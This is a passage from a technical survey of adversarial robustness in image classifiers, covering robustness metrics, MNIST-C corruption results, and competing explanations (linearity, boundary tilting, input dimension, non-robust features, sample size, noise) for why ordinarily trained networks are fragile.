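Here f(ε) is the accuracy under an attack with budget ε. Dividing by the starting accuracy f(ε₀) allows comparisons between networks that differ in clean accuracy, and dividing by the width of the interval puts R on a scale up to 1. If ε₀ is zero and the attack is perfect, each correctly classified image adds to the area until the budget reaches its d. R is then an average over those images:

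$$R = \text{mean of } \frac{\min(d_i,\varepsilon_1)}{\varepsilon_1}$$

For budgets from 0 to 0.1, networks A, B and C score 0.24, 0.60 and 0.47.

Because R divides by clean accuracy, an inaccurate network can still get a perfect score of 1. For example, a network that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has 10% accuracy with or without an attack. R is therefore useful only alongside clean accuracy.

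Medians and areas also depend on how well the search finds small changes that fool the network. Rusak and colleagues measured a median for an ordinarily trained ResNet50 on ImageNet. For each image, they drew noise in a random direction and scaled it up until the label changed. If the label never changed, they counted the distance as infinite, which would make a mean infinite but can leave the median finite. The median ℓ2 size was 39.0 with Gaussian noise and 16.2 with noise from a generator network trained to fool the same classifier. A gradient attack designed for each image would presumably find much smaller changes.

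A smaller budget can also reveal differences between weak networks. Rusak and colleagues attacked their ImageNet models at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit colour value. The undefended ResNet50 had 18.1% accuracy under this attack, and a version trained on noisy images had 28.1%. At the budget Croce and colleagues set for ImageNet, 4/255, which is almost sixteen times as large, both networks would probably have scored too close to zero to tell apart.

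### MNIST against CIFAR-10

Kunhardt and colleagues used R to compare networks of the same design trained on different data. They trained LeNet, ResNet50 and a fully connected network with 7,500 hidden units 20 times each per data set, without augmentation. They enlarged the MNIST digits to 32×32 pixels and gave them three colour channels so that the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks could have identical architectures and starting weights. They attacked the networks with FGSM at eight budgets up to 0.3. The results after full training are below, with standard deviations over the 20 runs in brackets.

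| Architecture | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 (0.011) | 0.097 (0.008) |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 (0.040) | 0.139 (0.038) |
| Fully connected | 0.313 (0.001) | 0.034 (<0.001) |

The MNIST networks scored four to nine times as high as their CIFAR-10 counterparts, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. This is good evidence that an MNIST baseline can't substitute for a CIFAR-10 one, whatever the architecture.

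To separate the effect of the images from that of the task, Kunhardt and colleagues blended each digit with a CIFAR-10 picture in equal parts and trained networks to name either the digit or the object. ResNet50 scored 0.30 on digits and 0.08 on objects, so the task matters even when the images are nearly the same. It scored 0.57 on plain digits, so the added picture matters too.

The small differences among the CIFAR-10 networks are harder to interpret. About nine tenths of the interval from 0 to 0.3 lies above the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or 0.031. Some of the CIFAR-10 curves rose again at the larger budgets. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change, but FGSM always moves the full distance and can overshoot a closer adversarial example. A network whose accuracy fell from 80% on clean images to the 10% expected from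 guessing under every attack would score about 0.125, close to ResNet50's result and above LeNet's. The ranking of architectures on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect how FGSM fails at large budgets.

Kunhardt and colleagues used FGSM, arguing that they didn't need a strong attack because they weren't proposing a defence. They accept that FGSM is weak and leave PGD to future work. Wong and Kolter's results count against their argument, since the gap between the two attacks was largest on the undefended networks.

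### Corrupted digits

Undefended networks also fail on common corruptions. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, altered the MNIST test digits in 15 ways, including blur, fog, shifts and superimposed lines. They tuned the strength of each corruption so that networks lost accuracy while people could still read the digits. The accuracy of a simple convolutional network trained on clean digits fell from 99.22% on the clean test set to an average of 90.68% over the 15 corruptions, or 91.21% if the clean set is counted as a sixteenth condition. Translation, which shifts the digit, and Canny edges, which leaves only its outline, account for more than half of the errors. The network averaged 95.1% on the other 13 corruptions.

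Mu and Gilmer compared this undefended network with five models from earlier work on robustness, and all five had lower averages. Three were convolutional networks trained on adversarial examples, two with PGD and the third with a generative adversary. The fourth was a capsule network, whose units output vectors instead of single numbers, and the fifth was ABS, which classifies digits with a generative model.

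| Test images | Undefended | PGD, first network | PGD, second network | Generative adversary | Capsule | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.22% | 98.40% | 98.45% | 98.93% | 99.39% | 98.99% |
| Brightness | 97.32% | 44.64% | 10.36% | 31.03% | 19.67% | 98.08% |
| Impulse noise | 95.20% | 57.47% | 55.72% | 50.26% | 85.45% | 97.10% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 65.21% | 50.08% | 62.31% | 16.31% | 52.14% |
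| Translation | 56.33% | 53.75% | 60.36% | 58.88% | 63.73% | 50.24% |
| Canny edges | 67.17% | 79.76% | 80.54% | 82.62% | 78.47% | 62.81% |
| Mean, with clean | 91.21% | 80.06% | 78.86% | 81.14% | 77.60% | 82.46% |

Results varied widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. Brightening the digits barely affected the undefended network but reduced one of the PGD-trained networks to chance accuracy. Translation was hard for every model. On Canny edges, all three adversarially trained networks beat the undefended one by more than 12 points.

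Mu and Gilmer also report the relative corruption error, which compares the accuracy a model loses with the accuracy a baseline loses:

$$\text{relative CE}_c = \frac{E_c^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}}{E_c^{b}-E_{\text{clean}}^{b}}$$

Under the brightness corruption, the first PGD-trained network's error rate rose from 1.60% to 55.36%, an increase of 53.76 percentage points. The undefended baseline's rose from 0.78% to 2.68%, an increase of 1.90 points. The PGD-trained network's increase was about 28.3 times as large.

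The mean of this ratio over the 15 corruptions is 4.49, and brightness accounts for 42% of the total. Without brightness, the mean would be 2.79. Translation, which made both networks misclassify more than 40% of digits, has a ratio of only 1.04. Because the denominator is the baseline's loss, a corruption that the baseline handles well can dominate the score.

Mu and Gilmer attribute the PGD-trained network's drops in accuracy to the pixel thresholds that networks can learn from ℓ∞ training on MNIST. If brightening the picture raises blank pixels to 0.6, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 returns 0.1 across the background, a pattern that never occurred in training. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, also crosses the threshold. Shot noise, which is milder, barely reduced the first PGD-trained network's accuracy. These results fit the explanation, but thresholds from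 ℓ∞ training can't be the only cause, because the capsule network, which has a different design, also collapsed on brightness and fog.

### The comparison with matched architectures

The undefended network in MNIST-C had a different architecture from the defended ones, which could explain its advantage. Rusak and colleagues removed this difference by comparing each of three defended MNIST networks with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. The three defences are PGD training in ℓ∞, a form of certified training, and DDN, which is adversarial training in ℓ2. In this table, the mean covers only the 15 corruptions.

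| Defence | Training | Clean | Mean | Impulse noise | Brightness | Fog | Canny edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | Ordinary | 99.1% | 86.9% | 96% | 88% | 50% | 72% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | Defended | 98.5% | 75.6% | 55% | 27% | 63% | 84% |
| Certified | Ordinary | 98.8% | 74.3% | 91% | 34% | 23% | 63% |
| Certified | Defended | 98.2% | 68.6% | 65% | 11% | 25% | 68% |
| DDN, ℓ2 | Ordinary | 99.5% | 89.8% | 96% | 95% | 79% | 63% |
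| DDN, ℓ2 | Defended | 99.0% | 87.0% | 97% | 72% | 64% | 66% |

All three defences lowered the mean, by 11.3, 5.7 and 2.8 points, so Mu and Gilmer's main result holds. The loss from PGD training is about the same size as in their comparison, where it was 11.8 points over the 15 corruptions. The networks in each pair share an architecture, but other details of their training may differ, and none of the figures includes a measure of spread over seeds. The 2.8-point drop is therefore less certain than the 11.3-point drop.

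The choice of baseline still matters a great deal. The three undefended networks differ by less than one point in clean accuracy but by 15.5 points on corrupted digits. The weakest scores 74.3% on the corrupted digits, below two of the three defended networks. With it as the only baseline, PGD training and DDN would both have seemed to improve robustness to corruptions.

Matching the architecture also reverses the result for fog. In Mu and Gilmer's table, fog appears to be a serious weakness of PGD training, with accuracy 26 points below the undefended network's. Compared with an undefended network of the same architecture, the PGD-trained network is 13 points more accurate. The relative error for brightness also falls, from 28.3 to about 6.4. Rusak and colleagues' PGD-trained network was less accurate on bright digits than Mu and Gilmer's (27% against 44.64%), but its baseline had also lost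 more accuracy than theirs.

The matched results partly support the thresholding explanation. Impulse noise lowered accuracy by 41 points for the network trained with PGD in ℓ∞ but did not lower it for the one trained in ℓ2. However, the undefended network matched to the certified one scored only 34% on brightness, so a network can fail badly on bright digits even without a defence.

Later studies agree more about brightness than about the average result across corruptions. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) tests smoothed classifiers, which take a vote over many noisy copies of an image. Accuracy on bright digits was 91.6% after training with Gaussian noise and 68.7% after SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial examples to the training. In *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, both adversarial and certified training failed on brightness.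 Certified training did better than ordinary training on the other corruptions, which conflicts with the loss of accuracy that Rusak and colleagues measured for their certified network. On some corruptions, ordinary and adversarial training perform almost the same. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) reports error rates of 0.8% and 0.9%, respectively, on sheared digits, and 3.1% and 3.0% on rescaled ones.

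Adversarial training reduces accuracy on corrupted images on some data sets but not others. On ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues found that it lowered ResNet50's average accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 29.1%, and its accuracy in fog from 45.8% to 5.8%. On CIFAR-10, however, RobustBench's undefended network scores 73.46% on corrupted images and ranks below several networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Many of those are much larger, but one adversarially trained network that is only slightly deeper than the undefended one scores 76.78%, even though its accuracy on clean images is more than nine points lower.

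## Why does ordinary training produce fragile networks?

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images but doesn't limit how steeply the loss rises around them. This allows a network to be fragile, but it doesn't explain why undefended networks are so consistently fragile, or why such small changes can fool them. Researchers have looked for the cause in the way small changes add up across long sums, the size of the images, the starting weights, the patterns in the data and the number of training examples.

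### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a single linear unit, which computes w·x + b from an image x with n pixel values. A perturbation η changes its output by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

$$w\cdot\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

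If the input has n pixels and the weights have an average size of m, the weighted sum increases by εmn. This increase grows with the number of pixels, although no single pixel changes by more than ε.

Suppose an MNIST-sized image has 784 pixels, every weight has size 0.05 and ε is 0.1. The aligned perturbation shifts the output by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per pixel, or 3.92 in total. If the output is the logit in a two-class problem, an attacker could push it from 2 to −1.92, cutting the probability of the correct class from 88% to 13%. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.005 × √784, or about 0.14, which is 28 times smaller. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio would be about 55.

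For a linear classifier, the same sum gives robust accuracy without running an attack. If the labels y are +1 or −1 and we ignore the limits on pixel values, the classifier labels an image x correctly under every allowed perturbation exactly when y(w·x + b) is greater than ε‖w‖₁.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that convolutional networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Designers choose units such as ReLUs partly because nearly linear units are easy to train. A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. FGSM treats the loss of the whole network as approximately linear, and the table shows the results.

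| Undefended model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression was fragile despite an error rate of only 1.6% on clean digits, so a model doesn't need depth to be fragile. The CIFAR-10 perturbation budget isn't comparable with those in earlier sections, because preprocessing gave the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5.

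A control experiment supports the idea that a perturbation's direction matters more than its size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% when trained on FGSM examples.

Comparing FGSM with PGD helps show how much of a real network's fragility the linear argument explains. If the loss were exactly linear, PGD could do no better than FGSM. On Wong and Kolter's small undefended MNIST network, FGSM caused about 61% as much accuracy loss as PGD.

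*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests linearity more directly. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces. The paper finds that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. It concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. That seems too strong, since a function can bend slightly many times and still rise almost in a straight line.

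### Boundaries that lean towards the data

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) accept that the effect of a perturbation grows with the number of pixels, but point out that the image's own contribution, w·x, grows too. If both grow at the same rate, a larger image is no easier to attack.

Tanay and Griffin tested whether images with more pixels make a linear classifier easier to fool. They trained two linear support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, to separate 3s from 7s. One used 28×28 images and the other used the same images enlarged to 200×200 by interpolation. Both had a 2.7% error rate. Fooling them on 99% of digits took perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Averaged over the pixels, this is a change of about 0.16 per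 pixel in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

They also built a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. Each 100×100 image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To cross its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and at that point a person couldn't name the class either. The classifier sums thousands of terms, but it isn't fragile in any troubling sense.

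Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes lies close to the data. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and the training images barely constrain the boundary outside that part. Suppose every image has two coordinates, a and z, where a is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and z is always 0. The rules "a > 0" and "a + 10z > 0" then agree on every image. However, the image (1, 0) is a distance of 1 from the first rule's boundary and only 1/√101, or about 0.10, from the second's. Tilting the boundary this way leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the smallest change that can fool the classifier about ten times smaller.

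The effect persists if the images vary slightly in the second coordinate. Tanay and Griffin calculate that, for normally distributed data whose variance in one direction is a millionth of its variance in the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of images. They attribute strong tilts to overfitting caused by insufficient regularisation. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

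These objections show that linear behaviour in many dimensions is not sufficient for adversarial examples, but the sum itself is still correct. A classifier is fragile when ε‖w‖₁ is large compared with its usual outputs, and tilting the boundary is one way this can happen. In the two-coordinate example, tilting raises ‖w‖₁ from 1 to 11 while the outputs on real images stay the same.

### Image size and the gradient

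In a network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of a linear model's weights w. A small ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) traces the size of this sum to the network's weight initialization.

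The usual initialization draws random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to the unit, which keeps signals a steady size from layer to layer. A unit with d inputs then has weights of typical size 1/√d. A perturbation aligned with the weights adds up their d magnitudes, so its effect grows as d × 1/√d = √d. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth in proportion to d because they held the average weight magnitude fixed. With weights scaled by 1/√d, doubling an image's width and height quadruples d but only doubles the predicted fragility.

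Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the √d rule holds at initialisation for networks of convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, whatever the weights. It also assumes that weights have mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs, that weights in different layers are independent, and that weights within a unit are uncorrelated. Residual connections and average pooling break these assumptions, and average pooling also makes the gradients smaller.

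Training also breaks the assumptions, so experiments tested the prediction on trained CIFAR-10 networks. Each network had six convolutional layers of 64 channels, followed by a linear output layer. Across several training methods and strengths of defence, a network's average gradient size predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly.

They then enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy didn't depend on image size, but after ordinary training the gradients still grew with √d, and networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable. Stronger PGD training weakened this dependence until it disappeared.

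This seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin, who found that enlarged digits were no easier to attack. The starting weights may explain the difference. Suppose each pixel becomes four identical copies. A classifier can keep its old response by giving each copy a quarter of the old weight, which leaves ‖w‖₁ unchanged. Random initialisation gives each copy about half the old weight, because the variance falls by a factor of four, so ‖w‖₁ doubles. A support vector machine penalises large weights, which favours the even split. Ordinary network training has no such penalty unless someone adds one. On this reading, large images are a risk because training doesn't undo the effect of the starting weights.

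Image size can't explain differences between data sets at the same resolution, such as the large gap that Kunhardt and colleagues found between MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with identical starting weights.

### Theorems about random networks

Networks with entirely random weights also have small adversarial perturbations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) summarises the earlier proofs. In 2020, researchers proved that for a random fully connected ReLU network of fixed depth whose layers become narrower, moving a d-dimensional input x by a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, can change the sign of the output. By 2023, others had removed the condition on width. A 2025 theorem showed that such perturbations also exist for convolutional networks, but the distance was larger and the theorem gave no efficient way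 to find them.

Daniely and Mehalel's theorem, from February 2026, gives a shorter distance and a method for convolutional networks that meet the following conditions:

- The network sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a single output. It has a constant number t of convolutional layers and one final linear layer, with no pooling.
- The positions in the input form a finite abelian group G, which for a picture means that its edges wrap around. G must have at least t elements and at least some constant number.
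- If layer ℓ has d_ℓ output channels, then d_{ℓ−1} ≥ c_w d_ℓ, where c_w is a universal constant. Every channel count, including the input's, lies between c_G log|G| and |G|, where c_G is another constant.
- The activation function σ is twice continuously differentiable, with σ(0) = 0 and bounded first and second derivatives. For every r, σ′(r)² + σ′(−r)² ≥ 2c² for a constant c. This excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it.
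- All weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero. Their variance is 1/d_{ℓ−1} in convolutional layer ℓ, which also divides its sum over n_ℓ filter positions by √n_ℓ. In the final layer, with N_t inputs, the variance is 1/N_t.

For any fixed input f whose values all lie between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of ℓ2 length O(1) flips the sign of the network's output with probability at least 0.95 over the random weights. The O(1) bound doesn't grow with the size of the input, but it does depend on the number of layers and the activation function. If most of the N₀ input values are bounded away from zero, the step is of order ‖f‖/√N₀. Even a random linear function needs a change that large, up to a constant factor.

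The proof combines three facts that each hold with high probability. The output has absolute value at most a, the gradient at the input has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient therefore stays at least 2C/3 long throughout that region. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to take a positive output below zero. With a = 1 and C = 0.5, for example, the path has length 4 and the output falls by at least 1.33. A further argument shows that one straight step also works.

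A step of length 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would change each value by about 0.018, less than the usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.031). But the theorem doesn't specify the constant, and a step of length 10 would change each value by about 0.18. Most MNIST pixels are blank, so the condition for the relative bound fails if blank pixels have the value zero.

The three-layer example network from the first section doesn't meet the conditions because it uses ReLUs, max pooling and zero padding, and its channels increase from 3 to 32, 64 and 128. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

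A bigger limitation of the theorem is that it doesn't establish whether training removes these nearby sign changes, keeps them or creates others. A random network hasn't learned to classify anything, so a sign change in its output isn't an error in the usual sense. PGD training can clearly produce robust weights on MNIST. The results on enlarged CIFAR-10 images suggest that ordinary training keeps some of the initial fragility, but this evidence is experimental and comes from one family of networks.

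### Patterns that predict well and break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that many of the directions an attacker exploits carry real information about the class, rather than being accidents of size, starting weights or overfitting. Using this information improves accuracy, so a network trained only for accuracy tends to use it, even if people can't see it.

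A small model shows how this can happen. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict in a simple setting. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a version with specific numbers, in which the label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d other features is Gaussian with mean 10y/√d and standard deviation 1.

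With d = 10,000, each weak feature has a mean of only 0.1 in the direction of the label and alone predicts the label correctly 54% of the time. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is almost never wrong. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 moves that mean from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. The same attack cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 90% accurate with or without the attack.

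The attack again relies on a long sum, but here using the sum gives the best clean accuracy. Training would still favour it with better regularisation or different starting weights.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For labels of +1 and −1, it is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

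$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta\in S} y\,f(x+\delta)\right]>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. To test whether such features exist in real images, they ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, pick a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each original class to another.
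3. Add a small adversarial perturbation that makes the network assign the image to the target class.
4. Relabel the image with the target class. A slightly altered picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat".
5. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images, again in the ordinary way.
6. Test the new network on the original test images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, yet the new network trained on it reached 63.3% accuracy with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule. Training on the original data gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed rule, compared with 96.6% for the original data.

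The lower score is more convincing because of the fixed rule. If every dog picture is labelled "cat", a network can fit the training set by recognising dogs and answering "cat", but it would then get dogs wrong on the real test set. The 43.7% must therefore come from what the perturbations added. With random targets, the visible content could help a little, because the perturbation may also slightly change robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite a reply in which Gabriel Goh measures this leakage and finds that it can produce a small amount of test accuracy.

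In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed fragile features from the data. Using an adversarially trained network, they altered an unrelated image until the network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to a chosen training image, then gave the altered image the chosen image's label. Ordinary training on such images produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robustness. When they built the images with an undefended network instead, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Ordinary training can therefore produce a robust network if the data contain the right features, but in this experiment adversarial training was needed first to select them.

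The same idea could explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from these images were easier to fool with adversarial examples transferred from the ResNet-50.

Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that don't transfer to other networks and can't be used to train a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile features are one source of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the remaining cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in a particular set of weights.

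Goh also pointed out a weakness in the definition. A useful, non-robust feature can be a mixture of a useful robust feature and a fragile one that carries no information. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition permits this, but reply that networks trained on such mixtures wouldn't have generalised as theirs did.

People may also be able to perceive the features better than the experiment suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses tests in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would assign. They did well above chance on most images.

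### Robustness needs more examples

Even a learner designed to avoid fragile features may not have enough data to do so. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two classes whose examples scatter around the opposite points θ and −θ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The point θ lies √d from the origin, and σ is at most of order d^(1/4). A single labelled example is then enough to build a linear classifier with at most 1% error, using the example multiplied by its label as the weight vector.

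To see why this classifier is fragile, suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. The single training example is a very noisy estimate of θ, but the noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 products. A new example gets an average score of about 10,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so errors are very rare. The noise in the weights doesn't cancel for an attacker, whose effect on the score depends on the weights' absolute values. These average about 4.1, so ‖w‖₁ is about 41,000 and a budget of 0.25 wipes out the average score. Averaging 25 training examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The average absolute weight then falls to about 1.17, and the attacker needs a budget of about 0.86.

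Schmidt and colleagues prove that on the order of ε²√d examples are enough to learn a robust classifier, as long as ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. They also prove that no learning method can do much better. When σ is of order d^(1/4) and θ is drawn at random, any method that sees fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost as bad as guessing. This lower bound applies to convolutional networks as well as linear classifiers, but only for data of this kind.

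The need for extra examples depends heavily on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is exactly 1 or −1, roughly imitating MNIST's ink and blank pixels. Linear classifiers still need many more examples for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to 1 or −1 undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough.

The experiments broadly match the theory. Schmidt and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network on MNIST subsets of different sizes, with and without PGD training. Reaching a given robust accuracy took far more examples than reaching the same clean accuracy. When they replaced the first convolutional layer with two fixed thresholds, the network needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. Even with ordinary training, the network with thresholds nearly matched the best robustness known at the time for ε = 0.1. The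 thresholds made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, robustness failed to generalise. A wide residual network with PGD training fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw a related pattern, with gradients becoming smaller on training images and larger on test images as training went on.

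More recent results are consistent with robustness requiring more data. The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was trained on many extra synthetic images, though its size may also have helped. The extra images may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into one part that measures accuracy and another that measures whether predictions stay the same under perturbation. Unlabelled images are enough to train a network for this stability, and doing so improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

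More data doesn't always close the gap in accuracy on unperturbed data between adversarially trained classifiers and ordinary ones. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that it can widen this gap in Gaussian and Bernoulli models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that extra data can help the clean accuracy of robust models, hurt it, or do each in turn. Neither result contradicts Schmidt and colleagues, whose theorems concern robust error.

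A shortage of training examples explains the difficulty of defending networks better than it explains the fragility of undefended ones. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) approximated training on infinite data for a controlled visual task. The remaining test errors were mostly hard cases near the true boundary between the classes. Adversarial examples still existed almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to the surface on which the task's images lie reduced adversarial errors by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise, which spreads the images beyond that surface, had a similar effect.

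### The link to random noise

Errors in random noise can reveal how close the nearest adversarial example is likely to be. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, first work this out for a linear classifier. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ below one half. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is therefore

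$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. Noise of this strength typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, so a typical noisy copy is more than 20 times as far from the original image as the nearest error is. The network still classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly because, in many dimensions, a random step points almost entirely along the boundary.

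To test whether the rule holds for networks, Ford and colleagues looked for the noise level that caused a 1% error rate around each test image and used PGD to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For most images in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests, the relationship between the two was close to the linear prediction. Individual images can still deviate from it. For an ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle", so the rule predicted an error of that kind at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found a different error, "indri", at only 0.024.

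Among all classifiers with the same error rate under Gaussian noise, those with a flat boundary give noisy images the greatest median distance to an error. Whatever the boundary's shape, that median can never exceed the distance in the formula above. This theorem applies only to noisy images, so a clean image could in principle be further from an error.

The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is one such exception. It resists small perturbations better than an undefended network, but Ford and colleagues found that it was no more robust to noise. They attribute this to a violation of the linear assumption. That explanation fits the thresholds in the network's first layer, because Gaussian noise can push individual pixels past them.

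If errors on noisy inputs and errors under attack are connected, training on noise should also help against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it helped moderately, though less than adversarial training did. Goodfellow and colleagues had found almost no benefit on MNIST, but they tested only one attack budget, which may have been too large to reveal a modest increase in distance to the boundary. The connection with noise shows that one cause could account for both kinds of error, but it doesn't explain why the boundary is so close.

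### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Most of these accounts agree that many small input changes add up in a long weighted sum, but they differ over where the large weights come from. Random initialisation, noise from a small sample, overfitting and useful but fragile features can all produce large weights, and more than one of these causes may affect the same network.

Boundary tilting and fragile features share a mechanism. In a model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, two Gaussian classes have opposite means, and the most accurate classifier gives each independent feature a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. Their weights are 1 and 40, so the boundary is nearly perpendicular to the axis of the second feature, which varies less. A typical example is only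 0.125 from the boundary. Without the second feature, that distance would rise to 1, but accuracy would fall from 98.7% to 84%. Tanay and Griffin's taxonomy includes tilts that improve accuracy as well as tilts that bring no benefit.

The relabelling experiment can distinguish these two kinds of tilt. If a boundary tilts in a direction that carries no information, a new network trained on perturbations along that direction should learn nothing about real images. The 43.7% score therefore rules out useless tilt as the whole explanation, but Nakkiran's perturbations show that some adversarial examples carry no useful information.

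When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged images by copying pixels, their networks became more vulnerable. Copying pixels adds no new patterns to the data, so the increase can't be explained by fragile features alone, but it could be explained by the starting weights. In the comparison between MNIST and CIFAR-10 at equal size, the starting weights were the same and only the data and the task differed, so fragile features are a possible explanation for a difference in vulnerability there, while starting weights alone are not.

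Evidence from small convolutional networks is uneven:

| Explanation | Network tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long sums | Small MNIST network, undefended | FGSM causes about 61% of the accuracy loss under PGD |
| Boundary tilting | Linear classifiers | Enlarged digits are no easier to attack |
| Image size and gradients | Six-layer CIFAR-10 networks | Fragility grows with √d after ordinary training |
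| Random weights | Untrained convolutional networks with smooth activations | Proof that a short gradient step changes the sign |
| Fragile features | ResNet-50 as the source network in the transfer test | Relabelled images teach real classes |
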